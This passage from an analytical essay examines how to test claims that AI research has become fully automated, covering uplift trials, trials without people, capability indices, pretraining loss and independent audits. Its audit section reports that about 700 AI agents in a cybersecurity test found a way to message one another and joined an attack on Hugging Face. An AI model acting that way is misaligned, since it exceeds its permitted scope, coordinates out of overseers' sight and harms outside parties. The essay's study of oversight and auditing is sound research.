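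Planted errors can also change the behavior they are meant to measure. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. When the researchers added displays that always contained a T, and pointed it out afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays. Later experiments suggested that this helps only when the planted targets closely resemble the real ones. A company that plants simple coding errors may therefore train its reviewers to find simple coding errors, and learn little about whether they would notice a badly designed experiment.

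Whoever runs the test may also have an interest in the score. *GAO's Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office, found that airports had not submitted complete results from threat image projection in any of the six years it examined. The screening agency also concluded that one of its programs for testing whether screeners catch smuggled items had produced unreliable results, with pass rates that were probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. An AI company would similarly have a reason to make planted errors easy to catch if it wanted to show that its staff still matter, or hard to catch if it wanted to announce full automation.

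Reviewers who fail the test may still be needed, because someone who stops one serious mistake in seven may save months of work. It's also possible that nobody is catching the agents' mistakes and the research is going badly as a result. Poor scores therefore support a claim of full automation only if the research still produces good results.

### One decision a month

A person who approves no changes may have more influence than the reviewers. Suppose a research director spends one hour a month deciding which line of research gets most of the computing power. Over 21 working days, the two reviewers in the illustration work 336 hours and approve up to 18,900 changes, so the director accounts for about 0.3% of the human time. But if the director's choice makes progress 1.4 times as fast as the agents' own choice would, removing the director would slow progress by 29% (1 − 1/1.4 ≈ 0.29). That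 exceeds the 25% limit in Cotra's test, even if removing both reviewers would make no difference.

Hours and tokens can understate human influence. One participant in Epoch AI's 2024 *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* cautioned that automation's effect might be much greater or smaller than estimated working hours suggest. Chan and colleagues write that if a company needed people only to set its overall research direction, and AI then took over that task too, progress might speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

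The director's importance also needs evidence, since people who make big decisions may overrate how much their decisions matter. A company could record the agents' recommendation and the director's choice before either side sees the other's. If the two nearly always match, the director may be redundant. But they could also match because the agents learned from the director's old memos what to recommend, or because the director ruled out the other options weeks earlier. The records should therefore go back to the first list of options and show who removed each one.

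Even good records would leave the value of the director's decisions uncertain, because the director makes only six in six months and the company never runs the rejected projects. To learn whether the director or the agents had better judgment, the company would have to let the agents carry out some of their own choices.

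## Experiments that withhold the AI or the people

A company can't tell who is responsible for its progress just by observing it. It needs a comparative experiment, such as letting the agents carry out some of their own choices. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the gain then comes from that computing power. The two estimates differ over how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody observed.

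A company could measure uplift by having some of its researchers work without AI. To test whether the researchers are dispensable, it could have some of the AI work without them. Suppose two laboratories each improve their models by 10 points a quarter on some scale, but would improve them by only 2 points without AI. AI has made both laboratories five times as fast. If the staff left, however, the first would still gain 9 points a quarter and the second would gain none. Only the first has automated its research, but an experiment that withheld AI would not reveal this difference because it would give the same result at both laboratories.

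### Sixteen developers in 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on uplift. METR ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, on a large software project they had worked on for years, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

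Without the coin flip, developers would have used AI on tasks where they expected it to help, and those tasks might have been quicker anyway. The developers also had to define each task before the coin flip. Otherwise, AI might have seemed to raise their output only because they split one task into three or wrote longer code.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Beforehand they had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

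Becker and colleagues found several likely reasons for the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI lacked much of the unwritten knowledge about them. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

This result is outdated because the study used tools that are now old. A participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* thought it would be a mistake to cite it even three months later. The gap between what happened and what the developers believed is still relevant because it's the main reason to distrust the self-reported gains in the companies' surveys. The same participant admitted to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. This became a serious problem in METR's next trial.

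### Why METR changed its method

METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the data were unreliable and that it would redesign the study. More developers than before had refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% had withheld some tasks from the study for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

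In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, and an example shows why. Suppose AI shortens five of a developer's tasks from ten hours each to two, and saves no time on five others that take two hours each. The total falls from 60 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the second five tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

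An outside analysis of the same data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on those where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. The tasks developers never submitted were probably more like the second group.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. As *cyborg evals* points out, an engineer who is used to AI may now be slower without it than a similar engineer was before AI existed. If a task took eight hours in 2024 and the same kind of engineer now needs 20 hours without AI, the savings measured in a trial will include time that AI saves only because people have lost practice. That time belongs in an estimate of what would happen if AI disappeared tomorrow, but not in an estimate of how much AI has added since 2024.

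METR considered several other designs, including shorter, more intensive trials for higher pay, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The second option would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but would make them even less willing to join. METR notes that trials may also become more expensive as AI improves, because finishing the tasks without it takes more and more extra effort. A cheaper alternative is to study records of how people use AI. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to try to put an upper limit on the gain from AI.

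METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that compared two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time on the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

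Participants in this design can't hold back tasks, and they have less reason to refuse to take part. But the design measures only the gain from one model to the next. METR could multiply the gains from several such comparisons, although each one would add error. If Opus 4.6 had made people twice as fast as some earlier model did, the combined gain would be 3.6 times. Another limitation is that a program can score the task, and AI tends to do best on tasks of that kind.

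### Three kinds of uplift

Even a trial that everyone joined would leave open which tasks to measure, because people do different work once they have AI. METR (2026) distinguished three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people do the work they would have done without AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster they do the work they choose to do with AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth, whichever tasks they do.

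METR's example is an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and makes four code changes, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't help with documents. The same work now takes six hours, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still spends half the day on code, and so now makes eight changes. Four documents and eight changes would have taken 12 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%.

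The uplift in value depends on how much the two kinds of work are worth together. METR uses the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so doing only one kind of work is worth nothing. The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The three figures differ more when AI helps much more with one kind of work than with others. The last column of the table shows the figures if a code change that used to take five hours now takes one.

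| Measure | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second case, a company could truthfully say that AI had made its engineers' work 1.7 times or three times as fast, but neither figure would equal the gain in value. The order in the table holds if people divide their time sensibly, but it could change if they spend hours on work of little use because AI has made it easy. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it easy.

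Agents working without people would also choose different tasks. They might abandon a line of research that needed a person's judgment and make up some of the lost progress in other research. An examiner should therefore compare total progress with and without people, instead of checking whether the agents can do every job people used to do.

### How to run a trial without people

Adding a group in which Fable 5 works alone would turn METR's pilot into a small test of whether people are dispensable. Testing a whole laboratory is much harder. Chan and colleagues propose randomized comparisons of people and AI as one metric, but warn that these need significantly more effort than tests or staff surveys. A trial of the claim that people are dispensable could follow six steps.

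1. Fix the scope. The trial uses the scope, permitted human roles, measure of progress and threshold that the company wrote into its claim. The company randomly assigns similar research programs to two groups, one with the usual staff and one without. If managers chose the programs, they might give the agents those that were already going well.
2. Block human input. Nobody, including contractors, may intervene in the second group's work. Its agents also lose access to the first group's code and memos, which would otherwise give them a supply of human ideas. The displaced researchers should not join the first group, because it would then have more help than usual.
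3. Hold compute equal. Both groups get the same total for running experiments and for running the agents themselves.
4. Let earlier human plans run out. The company should start measuring only when most new experiments come from ideas that the agents had after the people left.
5. Continue beyond one research cycle. The agents should finish a model and use it for the next round of research, because some mistakes in training it may become visible only then.
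6. Measure progress on tests the system has not seen. Someone outside both groups writes the tests and keeps them secret, so that the agents cannot tune their models to them. Whoever scores the models should not know which group produced them.

Extra compute can make up for missing people. Tadepalli uses the full version of Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 and labor includes the work of both people and AI. If the group without people had twice as much compute, it could match the other group's progress with only 57% of the labor (2^(−0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.57). The trial would then show no slowdown even though the people had been doing a lot of useful work.

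The same formula suggests that Cotra's 25% limit is looser than it sounds. With equal compute, the group without people would stay within the limit if it had at least 59% of the other group's labor (0.75^(1/0.55) ≈ 0.59). People could therefore supply about two fifths of the effective labor and still count as dispensable. The exponents are rough estimates, but any formula in which progress depends partly on compute will loosen the limit in a similar way.

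The company should also be allowed to prepare the agents before it removes the people. An agent may keep stopping to ask for direction because its harness was designed for someone to answer, as happened with Claude in the May speedrun. This is the reverse of the problem with engineers who are out of practice without AI. Removing the people suddenly would show how badly the current setup works without them, when a few simple changes might have let the agents continue.

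Prime Intellect's August runs had several features of such a trial. But the company compared the agents with a human record instead of a team working at the same time under the same conditions, so nobody can calculate a slowdown from the result.

### Illustration: a slowdown of 20%

Suppose a company runs the trial with 16 research programs, eight with people and eight without. The programs with people gain an average of 10 points a quarter and those without gain 8, so the measured slowdown is 20%. That is below the 25% limit, so the company announces that it has passed.

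The average could easily have come out differently, because some programs are luckier than others. If the results within each group have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

3 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 1.5 points

The 95% interval for the difference is 2 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or about −0.9 to 4.9 points. As a share of the normal 10 points, the slowdown is between −9% and 49%. (This treats the 10 as exact, and allowing for error in it would change the interval somewhat.) The agents might be slightly faster without people, or people might be responsible for almost half of the progress, so the trial cannot show whether the company met the 25% limit.

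With this much noise, the whole interval would fall below the limit only if the agents gained more than 10.4 points without people, which would mean doing better alone than with help. The trial could show that the company had missed the limit only if the agents gained less than about 4.6 points. Any result in between would be inconclusive.

More programs would narrow the interval, but a company whose true slowdown was 20% would need about 277 programs in each group. If the slowdown was only 5%, about 18 in each group would be enough, though an unlucky result could still spoil the trial. So this kind of trial is practical only if people make almost no difference or a very large one. The company could reduce the noise by pairing the programs, so that a team with people and a team of agents start from the same model and work on the same question.

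### Holidays and shutdowns

A staff holiday is a poor test of whether the agents can do research without people, because staff can queue up experiments beforehand and some will check on the agents from home. A holiday is also too short. A laboratory that gains 10 points a quarter gains only about 1.1 in ten days, so even a complete stop in progress would be hard to notice.

An examiner could still use the records from a holiday to find out how many agents sat idle, how long they waited and what they were waiting for. If half of them stopped on the second day because nobody had approved the next experiment, the company still depended on people, at least to approve experiments. If they all kept going, the examiner would need to check whether they did anything worthwhile or just worked through the queue.

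An unexpected absence of researchers would be better evidence than a planned one, because nobody could prepare for it, but only if its cause didn't also interrupt the AI's work. A network failure that kept researchers out might also stop the agents, and after a security incident the company would probably restrict both. When OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026, for example, people stopped the AI's work, so the pause doesn't show how the research would have gone without them.

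### Removing people also removes oversight

The main objection to a trial without people is that it could be dangerous. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They warn that a company with fewer researchers has less labor for oversight, and that those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code they need to spot errors. A full-scale trial would deliberately create these conditions for months, using the company's most capable models. If investors or governments treated it as the best proof of full automation, companies would also have a reason to run one before they knew how to do it safely.

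People could instead watch the agents without helping them. Agents leave extensive logs, which Chan and colleagues think could make agents' work easier to audit than equivalent human work. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. The observers could stop a run but not correct it.

But stopping a run is an intervention too, and it can make the results look better than they are. Suppose the company starts 20 programs without people and the observers stop four of them. The other 16 gain an average of 9 points, compared with 10 for programs with people. If the company leaves out the four, the slowdown is 10%. If it counts their gains as zero, the average falls to 7.2 points and the slowdown is 28%, which is over the limit. Zero may be too low, since a dangerous program might have made good progress, so the company should publish both figures and explain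 each stop.

The company could reduce the danger further by limiting the trial to small models on an isolated computing cluster, with a fixed budget and a time limit of a few weeks. It would learn less, because improvements to small models may not carry over to large ones, as the speedrun showed, and the agents would never have to decide whether to risk a major training run. A few weeks may also be too short for the agents to use up the plans people made earlier.

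Removing only a few people at a time can also mislead, because colleagues can cover for one another. If a researcher and a reviewer would both catch the same bad experiment, removing either one does no harm, but removing both could waste a month. A company that added up the results of several small trials might wrongly conclude that it needed nobody.

An experiment could also leave everyone in place and withhold only some of their corrections. When a researcher wants to correct an agent, a program randomly decides, with even odds, whether the correction goes through or the agent carries on without it. Corrections that concern safety always go through. This applies METR's 2025 method to human help instead of AI, and it could produce hundreds of comparisons a month while people kept watching.

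Researchers might try to get around the coin flip, much as the developers held back tasks from METR's trials. Someone sure that an agent was about to ruin an experiment could call the correction a safety matter, and the trial would then miss the corrections that mattered most. The method would also measure the value of one correction at a time, while the agents still benefited from the rest, so it could show that most corrections were unnecessary but not how the research would go if people stopped making any.

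## What the speed of AI progress can reveal from outside

If a company refuses to run these experiments or keeps the results to itself, outsiders could still test the models it releases. They might try to infer from how quickly the models improve that the company's research no longer depends on people.

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers can work day and night, and a company can run as many copies of them as its computers allow. Toner and colleagues describe a "productivity-multiplier model" in which AI first makes research about 20% more productive, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive as it takes over more of the work. Gains much smaller than 1,000-fold should also be visible. If agents raised a company's research labor tenfold and its computing power stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula (10^0.55 ≈ 3.5).

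### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI also built an index for mathematics alone, which illustrates how such a scale can work. It models the chance that a model answers a question correctly as

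P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these from the test results. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The best score among earlier kinds of model rose by 6 points a year. Each trend is a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. Extending the newer line to November 12, 2026 gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1.

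In November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly tied. The record is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of schedule, but still just inside the interval. The best score in June was 162.5, so the frontier gained 11.5 points in five months. That rate of about 27 points a year looks like a doubling, but if each of the two scores were off by up to three points, the rate could be anywhere from 13 to 42.

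The index would also be slow to show a real doubling in the pace of progress. If the pace suddenly rose from 14 to 28 points a year, the best score would take about five months to rise six points above the old trend line and leave the interval.

The change in 2024 shows that progress can more than double in speed while people still do the research, since the agents of that time were far too weak to replace them. Companies had started to use more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power when they answer. Epoch AI's April report fitted eight possible curves to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, though several curves that keep getting steeper also did well. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows models only five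 attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on.

### Pretraining loss

Loss, the measure used in the NanoGPT speedrun, can also track the progress of large models. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same code from its own codebase, kept out of their training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the number of equally likely tokens the model is effectively choosing among fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it.

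This doesn't mean that research became seven times as fast, because when loss has hardly moved for years, even an ordinary improvement will look enormous as a ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 153 on Epoch AI's index. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

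Measurement error may also explain part of the ratio. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the early progress. If loss had actually fallen by 0.044 a year before the break, the acceleration would be about 3.5 times instead of seven. But a tokenizer change in 2024 cannot by itself explain a break in 2026. OpenAI also concedes that the sample of code is small.

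Forum contributor gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated ideas and used computing power it already had. gw does not claim to know that this is true but considers it the hypothesis to beat. It fits the long flat stretch before the break, and it predicts that loss should fall more slowly again once the accumulated ideas run out.

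Better data could also lower the loss. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company that bought or generated better data might therefore improve its models quickly without changing who does its research.

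### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

Automated researchers should also speed up discovery, and many discoveries are public. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR study from August 2026, Cunningham and Rush looked for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and the two researchers warn that mistakes probably remain.

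Security showed the sharpest acceleration. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by August 5. Databases of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly. People may also have spent more money looking for vulnerabilities, which would raise the count even if each search were no more productive.

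In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a preprint may not contain an important discovery. Cunningham and Rush also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that AI had helped solve in 2026. They called this weak evidence of acceleration.

Algorithms are the closest of the three fields to AI research, and they showed no clear acceleration in any of seven series. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate of 50 rating points a year. Another series was the matrix-multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's AI-generated proofs had then lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as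 large as the previous six combined, and had shown that it can go no lower.

A series with so few steps can therefore look flat until just before a huge jump. A jump doesn't show that people are no longer needed either, since one person set the largest recent NanoGPT record. Cunningham and Rush also think it plausible that AI companies are finding better algorithms at an increasing rate without disclosing them, and those discoveries matter most for this question.

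### Other reasons for faster progress

In its assessment at Anthropic, METR tried to separate the possible causes of acceleration, using records that outsiders cannot see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result: since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's version of the index and Epoch AI's may also measure somewhat different abilities. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's at the top end.

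METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, but that neither company has had a second doubling. Reasoning training may have produced its gains later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speedup, we would expect OpenAI to have sped up again too. This is a serious objection to METR's estimate, although the data for each company are sparse.

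The arrival of a larger model is another possibility. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits quite well. METR had more evidence than these critics, but it says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

The most obvious rival explanation is more computing power, which a company can use for a larger final training run or for more experiments beforehand. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That makes giant training runs a less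 likely explanation, but the figure doesn't include earlier experiments. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share is based on this wider use of computing power for research.

If METR's 80% is right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. Researchers with better tools could account for that entire difference, so the 80% doesn't measure how much Anthropic could do without people.

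An outsider could learn more from a much larger speed-up. By the speed-up formula, if the same number of people work no faster than before and research becomes *k* times as fast, they can be doing at most 1/*k* of the original work. They could still be doing half of it after a twofold speed-up, but at most 1% after a hundredfold one. That 1% might include the decisions about what to try.

### Why full automation might not speed anything up

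People can become unnecessary to AI research without progress getting any faster. If agents took over the work of 1,000 researchers and did it just as well and as fast, the index would continue on its previous trend.

Agents also take computing power away from experiments. Suppose a company used all of its research computing for experiments and then gives half of it to agents. By Greenblatt's formula, the agents would have to supply about 76% more labor than the people they replaced to keep progress at the same pace (2^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.76).

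Computing power could limit progress more severely than that formula suggests. In July 2026 METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a new model of how AI may accelerate AI research. They ask whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Much depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Greenblatt's formula assumes that they can do so fairly well, because more labor always brings more progress, without any upper limit. Suppose instead that the two combine like this, with labor and compute both set to 1 today:

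progress = 1 / (0.55/labor + 0.45/compute)

Ten times as much labor would then make progress only about twice as fast, and unlimited labor would make it only 2.2 times as fast. An outsider who saw the pace double could hardly tell whether the company had ten times as much research labor or a thousand times as much. Nobody yet knows which formula better describes progress at a leading company.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs last three to four months. A company that runs them one after another can finish only three or four a year, even if its agents plan each one in an afternoon.

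Progress could also speed up where outsiders can't see it. The figures Anthropic published on December 4 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Tests of public models would not have shown that improvement.

### Two readings of the same data

At Toner and colleagues' workshop, people who expected fast progress and people who expected slow progress could both explain away evidence against their view. If AI struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, those who expected slow progress could see a lack of general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could see a software problem that would soon be fixed. When AI took over more tasks, the second group could see the start of a feedback loop. The first could reply that the easiest tasks always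 go first, so quick progress only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

Part of the disagreement is about what happens to people as AI improves. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, research may go very fast, but researchers keep finding that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In another model, AI takes over more of the research, but the gains become too small to keep progress accelerating. A doubling of the pace in 2026 is consistent with either model, and with the start of an explosion.

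The two sides could make such evidence more useful by agreeing in advance on what would count. METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), tried this by asking participants how likely a threefold acceleration was over some two-year period before 2029. It defined this as six years' growth in two years, measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Such definitions need care, since some participants still seemed to interpret the question differently.

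The following observations would help to separate the two views.

| What to watch | If automation keeps accelerating itself | If the speed-up had a one-time cause or people still limit progress |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | The slope keeps getting steeper | Scores follow a new straight line |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | It keeps falling quickly after the accumulated ideas run out | It returns to a slower decline |
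| Compute needed to reach a fixed loss | It falls faster each year | It falls at about the usual rate |
| Tasks that are hard to score | Progress speeds up there too | Most of the gains stay in coding and mathematics |
| Researchers' work | AI takes over new tasks as they appear | People keep finding tasks that only they can do |

Checking the last row requires information from inside the company, and checking the fourth requires better tests. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for setting research strategy, and warned that there may be little sign of progress on such tasks until shortly before full automation. The first row is the easiest to check from outside. The speed of progress has doubled about once at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a second doubling at either company, without a new training method or a surge in computing power, would be much harder to attribute to the causes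 critics have proposed so far.

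## How an independent audit would test the claim

The best evidence about whether people still do a company's research is in its own records, which outsiders cannot read. Investors have the same problem with company accounts, so they rely on independent auditors, who read the confidential records and publish an opinion on whether the accounts are right. An auditor could examine a claim of full automation in much the same way, though proving that no person helped with the research is harder than proving most of what appears in a company's accounts.

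### How auditors check accounts

When a company publishes its accounts, it makes a series of claims, which auditors call assertions. If it reports $5 billion in sales, its managers are asserting that the sales took place and that the amount is right. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, sorts assertions into five categories. The last column of the table adapts them to AI research.

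| Assertion | In company accounts | In a claim of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | The recorded sales took place | Agents did the work recorded under their names |
| Completeness | No sale or debt is missing | No human contribution is missing |
| Valuation or allocation | Each item has the right amount | Each contribution has the right weight, so a key idea counts for more than a corrected typo |
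| Rights and obligations | The company owns its assets and owes its debts | Work the company bought from contractors counts as its own |
| Presentation and disclosure | Each item has the right label | "Maintenance" does not include research decisions |

The auditor then gathers evidence that is sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). Under the PCAOB standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so a few hundred agent logs that the auditor chose at random would be better evidence than ten thousand that the company picked. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company or if the auditor obtains it directly.

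Auditors also test controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that large payments need two signatures. In an AI laboratory, the most important control would be a rule that people can reach the agents only through channels that record who did what. To test it, the auditor could ask an engineer to edit a file that the agents read, then check whether the edit appears in the log under the engineer's name. If the controls work, the auditor can trust the company's records more.

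An auditor also has to allow for dishonesty. The international standard ISA 240 helps auditors assess the risk of fraud and design checks to detect it, according to ACCA, a professional body for accountants. For a claim of full automation, the auditor would ask who gains from a false statement and which records those people could change.

In the final opinion, the auditor states a level of assurance, which is how confident they are in the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that auditors in other industries give either limited or reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, the auditor has done a modest amount of checking and reports nothing that contradicts the claim. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has done enough to state that the claim is right in every respect that matters, though even this is not a guarantee.

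### Why "nobody helped" is hard to prove

The claim that no person took part is mainly a claim of completeness. ACCA quotes the international definition of completeness, that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded". To check a recorded sale, an auditor can start from the record and look for the customer, the goods and the payment. To find an unrecorded sale, the auditor has to start from something else that would exist if the sale had taken place.

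Financial auditors can usually find outside evidence of an omission, because most transactions have two sides. If a company leaves a debt out of its books, the supplier still wants the money, so auditors check payments made after the end of the year for bills that belonged to that year. The same method would work for contractors at an AI company, since an invoice paid in August may be for work done in May. But it would miss a researcher telling a colleague over lunch that the agents are using bad data, because there would be no invoice. No outsider has a reason to record the conversation, and by August both people may have forgotten it.

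A recent investigation at OpenAI included a good check of whether its records were complete. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were taking a cybersecurity test, joined the attack on Hugging Face after finding a way to send one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and thought. To find out whether relevant transcripts were missing, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board, which was a separate record, and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most transcripts had small gaps.

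Even if all 100 messages had matched, the sample alone would have shown only that at least 97% of all messages had a match, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.97). This method can find hidden human help only if it left a second record.

A company that understates its automation is easier to check. If it says that its researchers still direct the work, an auditor can start from the recorded approvals and find out whether they took place (occurrence) and whether they changed anything (valuation). The records needed for this should exist.

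### The audit from start to finish

The claim worded earlier is that from January to June 2027, a company's research depended on people in only three roles: managers who wrote goals, a finance officer who approved budgets, and technicians. The company should appoint the auditor before January, because some records are hard to recover later. At OpenAI, for example, the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct them, so the investigators had to estimate them.

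First, the auditor and the company fix the wording of the claim and agree on what counts as a decision. The audit should cover all the company's research, because an auditor who sees only one project can draw the wrong conclusion about the company even after judging that project correctly. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness". For example, a company might show the auditor a team where agents do everything while fifty researchers in another building work on the next model.

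Next, the auditor lists every way a person could affect the research and, for each one, looks for a separate record to compare with the company's main record.

| Route | Example of human help | Main record | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and files | Editing instructions that agents read | Version history | Log-ins to the storage system |
| Chat | Sending an agent a hint | The agent's log | The chat service's own records |
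| Cluster access | Restarting a run from an earlier saved version | The agents' list of jobs | The cluster's list of jobs and users |
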